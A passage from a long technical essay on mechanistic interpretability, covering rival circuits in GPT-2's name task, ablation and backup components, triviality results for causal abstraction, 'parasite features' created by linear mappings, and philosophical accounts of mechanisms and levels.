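The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the graph or less, and both rank the right name higher every time. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that occur in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, they found pairs of circuits that were at least 91% accurate and shared 5.1% to 11.0% of their edges.

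A search that penalises overlap will find circuits with little overlap. This matters for estimating how often a researcher would find a different circuit by chance, but not for showing that rivals exist, because two circuits that both do the task are rivals however they were found. Without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points still shared only 18.5% of their edges, so the penalty explains only part of the difference.

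Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran searches that had no such aim. Mahale varied seven choices that analysts make, such as how to switch components off and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. In total, 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its combined edges. But many of these circuits don't fit equally well. Their sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and even if the largest circuit contained every edge of the smallest, the two would share only 0.1% of their combined edges. Accuracy ranged from 51%, hardly better than guessing, to 95%, depending on circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the conclusions an analyst would draw were more stable than those from random circuits.

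Chen and colleagues saw similar instability in older search methods. One method gave different circuits when they changed the order in which it visited the heads of a layer, and another did so when they changed only the names in the sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates this instability from non-identifiability. A circuit is non-identifiable if even unlimited data would not single it out, whereas unstable results may just mean the method is noisy. The pair of perfectly accurate circuits is better evidence of non-identifiability than Mahale's thousands of circuits, because both circuits in the pair pass the same test.

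Rival circuits differ less when they have to pass a stricter test. Using a method called Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4% when each circuit only had to get the task right. The lowest overlap was 34% when each circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

All these figures compare where circuits are located in the network. Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same algorithm, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can be interchangeable. The measured difference in location also depends on which units are counted. Chen and colleagues' two circuits share 64.2% of their components, but this is not much above the 54% expected by chance, since each circuit uses about 70% of all components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that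 circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons vary from one example of a task to the next.

### Backup components and the effect of switching things off

Chen and colleagues tested a circuit by setting the signal along every edge outside it to zero, which never happens when the model runs normally. Wang and colleagues had instead replaced each activation with its average, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activity of earlier ones.

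Wang and colleagues also found that when they disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight of these backups, which look unimportant when removed one at a time from the intact model but important once the three main name movers are gone. A search that avoids the name movers can therefore assemble a working circuit from backups. That circuit would do the task without describing how the intact model does it. Chen and colleagues argue that their two circuits are not backups, because both are active in normal operation, but running each circuit with the rest of the model silenced can't establish that.

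The word "backup" may be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from important neurons in four language models, and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the answer. The contributions changed in a nearly straight line from the start, whereas a reserve would have done nothing until the signal had fallen far enough. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed the signal, so they opposed it less as it weakened. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect behaved this way. A researcher who deletes a component sees only one point on the line and can't distinguish a reserve from an opposing force that was there all along. The researcher also doesn't choose which point, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average changes the signal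 by different amounts on different inputs.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues repeated their search on the name task 20 times, and only 11 edges occurred in every circuit. Even so, 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly share no edges. The 11 edges alone still gave over 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search among them produced the sparsest circuit they found, which has three edges and 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head called 10.7, and from the head to the output.

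Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a "negative name mover". In the intact model it attends to names and lowers their scores, which on balance works against the right answer. By itself, it probably gets the right answer by counting. With all other edges at zero, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should give every position about equal weight. It then lowers a name's score for each occurrence. John occurs twice and Mary once, so Mary ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the three edges do the task by a method that the head doesn't use in the intact model.

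In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, meaning the model usually ranked the wrong name higher. In a simple chain, one cut would break the path as surely as two, so this result suggests that the edges also matter through routes that the three-edge circuit leaves out.

When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. The task mixes sentences where the right answer is the first name with sentences where it is the second. When they searched on each pattern separately, they found circuits that worked well without any of the three edges, and they conclude that no component is indispensable. That conclusion is too strong, because a circuit for a single pattern may be solving an easier task. It could always pick the first name, or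 always the second, without detecting which name occurs twice. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task worked on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

### A theoretical reason to expect many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that circuits are not unique. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A large graph contains an enormous number of circuits with s edges. Divide the space of possible scores into small boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box and so have nearly equal scores. If one box contains enough circuits, at least two of them must also share few edges. Small differences in the scores don't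 change the answer, because if the model's answer outscores the alternatives by a margin γ, changing every score by less than γ/2 leaves it with the highest score.

This makes non-uniqueness plausible but doesn't prove it for a real model. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but both could be wrong, because the proof only assumes that they agree with the full model. It also assumes that contributions simply add up, which is doubtful when one removes 96% of the edges.

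The number of boxes is a further problem because it grows exponentially with the number of scores checked. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, one for each attention head and MLP, so there are at most about 2^152 circuits of any given size. Even with only two boxes per score, D scores give 2^D boxes, which outnumber the circuits once D is greater than 152. For a test on several hundred sentences, the counting argument therefore does not guarantee that rival circuits exist, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

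### Groups of neurons that change an answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a search for rivals among individual neurons in more recent models. The interpretability company Goodfire had found that removing a group of 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons would work instead.

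One of the experiments shows that a group of neurons can matter for a set of questions without holding information specific to each one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same 12 neurons also mattered for new capital questions. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relies on. Copying in values from other real inputs reveals this problem, which a comparison with random neurons would miss.

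The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question of this kind, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a simpler question, in this case one whose answer is "Simba". Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

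Overwriting all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and overwriting 12 random neurons never did. The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. On questions where overwriting the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. This was common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing the Qwen results.

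These subsets need not be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer changes once their total exceeds the model's margin. If a proposal passes by 60 votes to 40, any 11 of its supporters could defeat it by changing sides. There are many such groups of 11, some with no members in common, and none of them is the group that decided the vote. Yavuz's results therefore count against calling a particular group of neurons necessary, but they don't show that the model runs more than one algorithm. They also cover only the 12 neurons chosen for each question, and only changes at the last token of the prompt.

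## Limiting how a description may be mapped onto the network

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means little if the researcher was free to choose any mapping, because with enough freedom almost any description fits almost any system. Philosophers debating what makes a physical object a computer noticed this long before anyone looked for algorithms inside trained networks.

### Whether a rock runs a program

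According to one early account, an object runs a program if we can match its physical states with the program's states so that the object changes state in step with the program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that almost every object would then run almost every program.

Without limits on the mapping, even a rock can count as running a traffic light controller, which goes from green to amber to red and back to green. The rock is never in exactly the same microscopic state twice. If we label its states at four successive minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4, and count r1 and r4 as "green", r2 as "amber" and r3 as "red", the rock has gone through the controller's cycle. A longer list of states would extend the match to a day. Searle's example was a wall, in which some pattern of moving molecules would match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

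Philosophers call these triviality arguments. If they succeed, saying that an object runs a program tells us nothing about the object. The rock contributes only a series of different states, and the traffic light comes entirely from a list somebody wrote afterwards.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the definition is too weak. A real controller would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. If a pedestrian had pressed the button, it would have turned the light red sooner, but our list doesn't cover what the rock would have done. A program's state also has parts. The controller, for example, stores the colour of the light separately from whether anyone has pressed the button. Chalmers required that each part of the program's state correspond to a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations between the parts as in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard present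 causal abstraction as a more exact version of this requirement.

The reply works fairly well for rocks and walls. Neural networks are harder because they have an enormous number of interacting parts, and a translation lets us redefine those parts before matching them to the description.

### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a triviality result for neural networks. If the mapping may be any one-to-one redescription of each layer, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

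- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
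- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on every input.

The result covers interventions that copy values from real inputs, including several at once, which is the kind that researchers normally use.

The same-or-different task shows how the proof works. We can read each of the 16 inputs as a binary number, so (1, 0, 1, 0) is input 10 and (1, 1, 0, 0) is input 12. If a network solves the task and has a hidden layer of four neurons whose activations differ for all 16 inputs, we can redescribe that layer with four new coordinates, each holding the input's number. The activations for input 10 become (10, 10, 10, 10), and those for input 12 become (12, 12, 12, 12). This translation is legitimate because the input's number is enough to recover the original activations.

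Now we claim that the first coordinate holds B1, the variable that records whether the first pair matches. We can read B1 off this coordinate because it identifies the whole input. Copying it from input 12 into a run on input 10 gives (12, 10, 10, 10). No input produces this combination, so we may choose which activations it stands for. The first pair of input 12 matches and the second pair of input 10 does not, so the algorithm's answer is "no". We therefore let the combination stand for some unused setting of the neurons that makes the network output "no". If we match the algorithm's answer in this way for every other combination, the IIA is 1.

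Another researcher thinks the network stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. Inputs 10 and 12 both begin with a 1, so copying the first object from one to the other changes nothing, and this algorithm outputs "yes". The second researcher lets (12, 10, 10, 10) stand for activations that lead to "yes", and also gets an IIA of 1. The two researchers' mappings translate the same exchange into different physical changes to the neurons, so they don't disagree about any one of those changes. Each researcher worked out the algorithm's answer in advance and built it into the mapping.

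The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry forward the information that later steps need. Some settings remain unused even if the list of inputs is infinite, because a continuous range of activations contains more values than any list can.

The condition about lost information matters because when a network discards information, some algorithms can't fit it under any mapping. The hand-built same-or-different network doesn't meet this condition. Its first two hidden neurons are both 0 whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). The sources (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) therefore produce identical activations in the hidden layers, so copying from either into the base (1, 0, 1, 0) must have the same effect under any mapping. But the algorithm that stores the first object requires a "no" after copying the 0 from the first source and a "yes" after copying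 the 1 from the second, so it can't fit this network.

Language models probably offer little protection of this kind. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, and they observed no collisions in the small networks they trained.

### What learned mappings achieved

A mapping can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings of three types. The identity mapping leaves the neurons as they are and assigns whole neurons to variables. The linear mapping is essentially the rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses. The non-linear mapping is itself an exactly invertible neural network, whose depth and width the researchers could choose freely.

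On the same-or-different task with linear mappings, the algorithm that compares each pair fitted the network well in early layers and poorly in the third. With non-linear mappings, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The finding that the comparison happens at a particular place in the network therefore depends on choosing to consider only linear mappings. The most complex mapping also reached an IIA of over 80% on the first layer of an untrained network with random weights.

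Sutter and colleagues then tested the Pythia language models on the name task from the GPT-2 experiments. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the sizes they tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task. Yet non-linear mappings fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

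Untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still get a perfect IIA score, because IIA counts runs in which the researcher swaps activations between inputs, and the mapping can send the resulting combinations to activations that produce the right answer. In an ordinary run, applying the mapping and then undoing it leaves the activations unchanged, so the model gives its usual wrong answer. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA exposes this mismatch, but the check doesn't help when the model does solve the task, which is the usual case.

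Only the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed at about 50% with all three types of mapping. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the hidden layers contain this information, and they suspect that their non-linear mapping was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the contrived mappings "could not even be learned", but that is true only of this algorithm.

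For the Pythia models, the learned mappings also had low IIA on test sentences when the names differed from those in the training sentences. A mapping that has memorised what to do with particular names is weak evidence of how the model handles names in general.

### A circuit that fits only after rewiring

Even a small network can have a contrived mapping. The second circuit for the same-or-different task, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call M\*, computes D1, its comparison of the first pair, but takes its answer from D2 alone. To match M\* to the algorithm that compares both pairs, their translation takes B1 from D1 and sets B2 to 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal.

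On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), D1 is 0 and D2 is 1. The translation gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, which is right because neither pair matches, and both the circuit and the algorithm output "yes". If we set B1 to 1, the algorithm compares 1 with 0 and outputs "no". If we only set D1 to 1, the circuit still outputs "yes" because D2 hasn't changed. To get a "no", we must also rewire D2 to check only the second pair, which makes it 0.

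Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that M\* implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives reliable control. Every change to the algorithm has a recipe for changing the circuit, the result is always as predicted, and one can change a single variable without disturbing the rest. If causal explanation is only about what would happen under various manipulations, the translation provides everything such an explanation needs. They add that the claim that M\* implements the algorithm may still explain very little.

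The minimal sense is too weak for someone who wants to know what steps the circuit takes. Before anyone intervened, no variable in M\* depended on the second pair alone, and the comparison of that pair appeared only when the researcher installed it. A useful restriction on mappings should exclude this translation but allow the rotations that revealed real structure in trained networks.

### Simplicity and untrained baselines

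An obvious remedy is to give a description less weight if it needs a more complex mapping. Results from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model give some support for this. The model began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear mapping with eight layers fitted almost perfectly throughout training, but mappings with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. As the model learned the task, a simpler mapping was enough to match the algorithm to the network.

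The complexity of the mapping matters, but it is unclear how much to allow. Suppose one description has an IIA of 95% with a linear mapping and another has 100% with a two-layer non-linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the information needed to describe it, but they never agreed on a standard. The measure of complexity is also partly a choice, because a function that needs many layers in one type of mapping may be simple to write in another.

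Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is easier to justify. If the algorithm fits equally well there, the fit can't be evidence of anything the network learned. This baseline would have shown immediately that the perfect scores on the Pythia models were uninformative. However, it tests the method more than the description. If the search succeeds on both copies, the trained network may still run the algorithm, but this search can't establish whether it does. If the search succeeds only on the trained copy, training has made some difference, but two rival algorithms could both pass.

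### Why linear mappings are attractive

Most researchers avoid the triviality theorem by allowing only linear mappings. One reason is that each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use any variable that can be read off with a weighted sum. Linear methods have also located variables for sentiment, grammar, arithmetic and the truth of statements. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the mapping was finding computation the model performs and not adding to it.

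Sutter and colleagues find this last observation persuasive but admit they can't give a formal reason why it should count. The linear score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute part of the solution.

Allowing only linear maps may also exclude correct descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat strings of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so two occurrences of the same symbol lie along the same line at very different scales, and no rotation separates them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who search only for linear variables are unlikely to find one. The success of a method that assumes linearity therefore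 can't establish that networks represent variables linearly.

### Parasite features

Even a linear mapping can find a variable that the model doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. An absurd hypothesis about the new model is that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. If this were true, the model would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

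Let g be the value of the inert neuron and n the model's value along the direction that controls the verb. A negative n gives "is" and a positive n gives "are". Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −0.5 for both. The mapping replaces g and n with their sum, s = g + n, and their difference, d = g − n. Apart from scale, this is a rotation by 45 degrees.

For the man, g = −1 and n = −0.5, so s = −1.5 and d = −0.5. For the woman, g = 1 and n = −0.5, so s = 0.5. We copy s from the woman's sentence into the man's, which gives s = 0.5 and d = −0.5, and then convert back:

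n = (s − d)/2 = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

The value is now positive, and the model continues with "are". In the opposite direction, n becomes −1.5 and the model continues with "is". Gender seems to control the verb, although the only neuron that registers gender in this example is connected to nothing. The mapping has used a difference in g to change n.

*Parasite Features* gives this name to any variable that a mapping creates by linking two causally unrelated directions. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the steering direction changes the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear mapping can link them if the groups are far enough apart and compact enough. Suppose the groups lie beyond +m and −m on the discriminative direction, and the output is certain beyond +t and −t on the steering direction. The condition is

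gap / spread > (reach + t) / 2m.

Here "reach" is the largest steering value that occurs on real inputs, "spread" is the greatest distance within one group, and "gap" is the smallest distance between any real input and the threshold t. The right-hand side is the amplification needed to turn a difference between the groups into a change of output. The inequality ensures that the same amplification doesn't also turn the small differences within a group into a change of output. A similar result holds under stricter conditions for pure rotations, which can't amplify.

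Real models have no inert neuron added for the purpose, so the researchers looked for existing directions instead. Their mapping rotates the whole layer and then applies an unrestricted linear map to two of the coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, this mapping made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, with strong effects across the layers. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

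This result would fool nobody, because in ordinary use the model still writes "is" after "the woman". The second experiment, on the carried 1 in two-digit addition, is more worrying. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed the carry as a plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, so its ordinary answers don't contradict the claim that it uses a carry. If the model stores the carry, taking "no carry" from 18 + 11 and copying it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping could. A researcher might have reported this as proof that Llama adds by the schoolbook method.

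To check, the researchers moved inputs to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the mapping had found and recorded how the answer changed. The model itself separated sums with a carry from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For comparison, they ran the same test on genuine subject-verb agreement in number. There, singular and plural sentences lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so a sentence moved to where the other group lies gets the other group's verb.

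Deleting the plane altogether lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model hardly needs the plane to add, because the drop is slightly larger than random deletions would predict and models can compensate for deleted parts. The same carry direction could also be linked to changes of amounts other than ten, which would be odd if the mapping had found a real carry. None of this rules out a carry variable in Llama, since the model might store one non-linearly.

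### The dispute over dormant directions

*Parasite Features* takes up an earlier disagreement about whether interventions can create illusions of this kind. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that they can, using a pair of directions. One varies with the input, but later layers ignore it. The other would change the output if it varied, but it is dormant, meaning it stays the same on all real inputs. An exchange along a line between the two uses the variation in the ignored direction to change the dormant one, which then affects the output. They concluded that a variable found this way is unfaithful to the model, because the intervention relies on activity that later layers ignore.

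Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that relying on ignored activity isn't a fault in itself. Suppose an earlier layer stores a variable by raising neurons x and y together, and a later layer reads only x. Half of the stored pattern then lies in a direction that the later layer ignores. An exchange that copies the whole pattern changes y as well as x, but the variable is real and the model uses it. (Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, was an author on both sides.)

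The example suggests checking whether the part of the activity that changes the output already carried the variable before the exchange. This matters more than whether the exchange touches ignored activity. In Wu and colleagues' case, x already varies with the variable on ordinary inputs and the later layer responds to x, whereas in Makelov and colleagues' case, the direction that changes the output doesn't vary until a researcher intervenes.

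Parasite features make the problem more general, because neither direction has to be ignored or dormant. A model may use its gender direction to choose between "he" and "she" and its number direction for every verb. The mistake is to link the two directions. It is hard to say when two directions are unrelated, and *Parasite Features* gives only an informal account. It counts them as unrelated if they concern independent features of the training data, such as gender and number, or if moving along one never affects how the model responds to the other. We know in advance which features of English grammar are independent, but when a model's algorithm is unknown, that is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

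### Naturalness, representation and use

Some philosophers would exclude contrived mappings by requiring the high-level states to be natural, meaning that the low-level states grouped together have something in common besides being listed together. The rock's r1 and r4 fail this test, as does the rewiring of M\*. But something has to determine which groupings are natural. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the effects of manipulation don't determine this, since a contrived mapping can give perfect control. In a network, similarity could mean nearness in activation space, but nearby activations may lead to different answers, and distant ones to the same answer. Where the architecture favours certain axes, as the MLP's neuron-by-neuron rule does, those axes provide a less mysterious standard. But they exist in only part of the network and may not match the variables that the network has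 learned to use.

Others hold that computation requires representation, so we should first find out what a network's parts represent and then accept only mappings consistent with that. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for saying that a part represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition barely helps against the triviality theorem, because every coordinate in the theorem's construction carries information about everything. The second helps more, and it counts against saying that the inert gender neuron represents gender, because the network doesn't use that neuron.

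Because of the third condition, anyone who relies on representation can't choose between descriptions by best fit alone. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. A description that includes this exception in its algorithm fits the network perfectly, but under it the network has made no mistake, because it has correctly detected "matching, or this particular pair". To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler description without the exception, which fits slightly worse.

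Using what a network's parts represent to limit the mapping may also be circular. The parts in the middle of a network aren't attached to anything in the outside world, so what they represent depends largely on their causal role. We find that role by fitting an algorithm to the network, which already requires a mapping. An account of representation could avoid this circularity only if it drew on independent evidence about these middle parts.

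Requiring that the network itself uses the variables seems more promising, as the condition about use suggests. Geiger, Harding and Icard favour variables that are "native" to how the system works, mainly because descriptions built on them are more likely to hold for new inputs. *Parasite Features* shows how to test for this without first settling what the variables mean, by checking where the real inputs lie and whether the model needs the part in question.

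Méloux and colleagues offer a related test that adds noise to the variables a description leaves out. The theorem's construction uses those variables to carry information forward, so the noise would probably break it. They also assign each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables and intervene on several variables at once. These two requirements don't rule out the theorem's construction, which satisfies both after its translation. Méloux and colleagues concede that someone could still make a mapping complicated enough to pass all three requirements.

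### Blocks of variables that training can recover

Another approach is to ask which changes of mapping are harmless. Under stated assumptions, some learning methods provably recover certain blocks of variables, though not the individual coordinates inside a block. Two training runs may then describe the same block with different coordinates, or list the blocks in a different order. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that if each high-level variable has its own block, every causal abstraction still holds after any one-to-one change within the blocks and any reordering of the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of where each block went.

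They also prove that no wider class of changes is always safe. Suppose two variables, X1 and X2, are each 0 or 1, and each is its own block. We replace them with Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 otherwise, and Y2, which equals X2. This loses no information. But the intervention "set X1 to 0" becomes "make Y1 equal to Y2", which doesn't set either variable to a fixed value. Reading X1 also requires both new variables, so X1 no longer has its own block.

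The translation of M\* mixes its variables in almost exactly this way, since it defines B2 by whether D1 and D2 are equal. If D1 and D2 are separate blocks, the translation falls outside the safe class. This objection is more precise than calling the translation unnatural, but it isn't a complete refutation. A change outside the class must damage at least one abstraction, but it may leave a particular one intact. For example, suppose four variables form two blocks, {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, and the first high-level variable records whether X1 and X2 differ. Flipping both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether X1 and X2 differ.

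Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They generated artificial data from two independent pairs of numbers, trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, and kept the five that reconstructed the data well enough, which were the reference and four others. They changed one concept by editing a block in the reference, then transferred the edit to the other four with a block-by-block mapping. The outputs were close to what the true process would have produced, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit. This is encouraging, but the autoencoders' design matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to find which block held which concept.

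The theorem also takes the blocks as given, which is a large assumption for a language model. The choice of blocks matters even in the network that computes "x1 and x2". If each of its two hidden neurons is a block, the 20-degree rotation that revealed its separate inputs isn't allowed, because it mixes blocks. If the two neurons form a single block, the rotation is allowed, but both inputs then belong to one high-level variable, and the description no longer shows that the network keeps them separate.

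## Checking that the description's units are parts of the network

We can use Zaghw and colleagues' theorem to determine which changes of mapping are safe once we have divided a network into blocks, but not to decide how to divide it. Similarly, a biologist could divide a horse into four slices of equal thickness that together make up the whole horse, but nobody would explain digestion by what each slice does. The stomach is a part of the horse in a sense that the second slice isn't. A high-level description of a network can fit well even if its variables correspond to slices like these rather than to parts of the network.

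### Levels inside one mechanism

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end. At a synapse, for example, one nerve cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. If a description has the form A → B → C, its author should be able to name the activity behind each arrow. A circuit diagram is incomplete if an arrow shows only that one part matters to another.

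William Bechtel and Carl Craver used this idea to define levels. An item is at a lower level than a whole if it is one of the working parts whose organised activities make up the whole's activity. When a rat learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus forms a map of the maze, partly because synapses in the hippocampus grow stronger. They grow stronger partly because of receptors of a particular type. Each step down, from rat to hippocampus to synapses to receptors, leads from a working whole to one of its components. The organisation matters because a clock stops working if its parts are rearranged, whereas a pile of sand has the same mass however its grains are arranged.

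Levels of this kind apply only within one mechanism. A rat's hippocampus is at a lower level than the rat's learning, but it is neither above nor below anything in an elephant. Older accounts sorted the whole of nature into layers, by size or by the science that studies each layer. In *Levels of Organization*, the philosopher Markus Eronen objects that microchips, brains, neutron stars and glaciers don't all fit into one set of layers, and that it makes little sense to compare the level of a brain with that of a glacier. Size is a poor guide to level in networks too. An attention head has far more weights than an MLP neuron, but it isn't at a higher level than the neuron, because the neuron isn't one of its components.

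Mechanistic levels also differ from Marr's. Mechanistic levels relate a whole to its components, such as a rat to its hippocampus, while Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same thing. An algorithm is therefore not a component of the computation it carries out. We should look among a network's parts for the items to which the mapping assigns the algorithm's variables, rather than for the algorithm itself.

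Eronen doubts that even local levels are very useful. Once we know what is a part of what, and how large everything is, the word "level" seems to add little. The mechanistic account can't rank two items unless one is a component of the other, and its defenders accept that "at the same level" means only that neither item is a component of the other. This concession matters little here, because to assess Anna's description of the adding network we need to know whether a working part of the network holds *a* + *b*, and ranking everything else would not help.

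### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding which of the things inside a system are its working parts. According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the test requires that the thing be a part of the system, that ideal interventions on it change what the system does, and that ideal interventions on what the system does change it. Neuroscientists run both kinds of experiment. They damage a rat's hippocampus to see whether the rat still learns, and they put a rat in a maze to see whether its hippocampus becomes active.

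Both experiments are easy to run on a neural network. We can change the input and record the unit's activity, or overwrite the unit and watch the output. The inert neuron in *Parasite Features* fails the second experiment, because it registers the subject's gender but overwriting it doesn't change the output. Yavuz's 12 neurons for questions about capital cities fail the first, because their activity hardly varied with the question, even though the answers depended on them. Like a radio's power supply, they are necessary but don't explain why the output is one thing and not another. They might still count as parts of a different mechanism, such as one that recognises questions about capitals, because a mechanism is always for some particular behaviour.

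Several philosophers think the test is incoherent. It extends James Woodward's theory of causation, as Craver, Glennan and Povich explain in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. In that theory, X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X changes Y, where an ideal intervention can affect Y only through X. But the rat's learning partly consists of changes in its hippocampus, so nobody can change the learning alone and see whether the hippocampus changes as a result. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter made this objection in 2016, and Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, agrees that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulability impossible. Schindler, in *Mechanistic explanation*, objects instead that mutual manipulability treats part and whole symmetrically, even though the parts explain what the whole does and not the other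 way round.

These objections count against the idea that a whole and its parts cause changes in each other, but not against the experiments. Putting a rat in a maze changes its surroundings before it changes anything in its hippocampus, and changing a prompt changes a network's input before it affects any neuron. We can therefore restate the test using only ordinary causes that precede their effects. A component is something inside the system that the input affects and that in turn affects the output. This also answers Schindler, because the components are the steps by which the input leads to the output, and the whole is not a step in anything its components do.

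The restated test is still permissive. In the adding network, the first two hidden neurons pass as a pair and so do the last two, so the test can't distinguish between Anna's and Ben's descriptions. Even a parasite feature can pass. In the verb example, changing the subject's gender changes the variable *s*, and changing *s* by intervention can change the verb. A stricter test would require that the change an input produces in the unit also affects the output. On an ordinary run, "the woman" raises *s* but the verb remains "is", so *s* fails the stricter test.

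### Whether an algorithm needs parts

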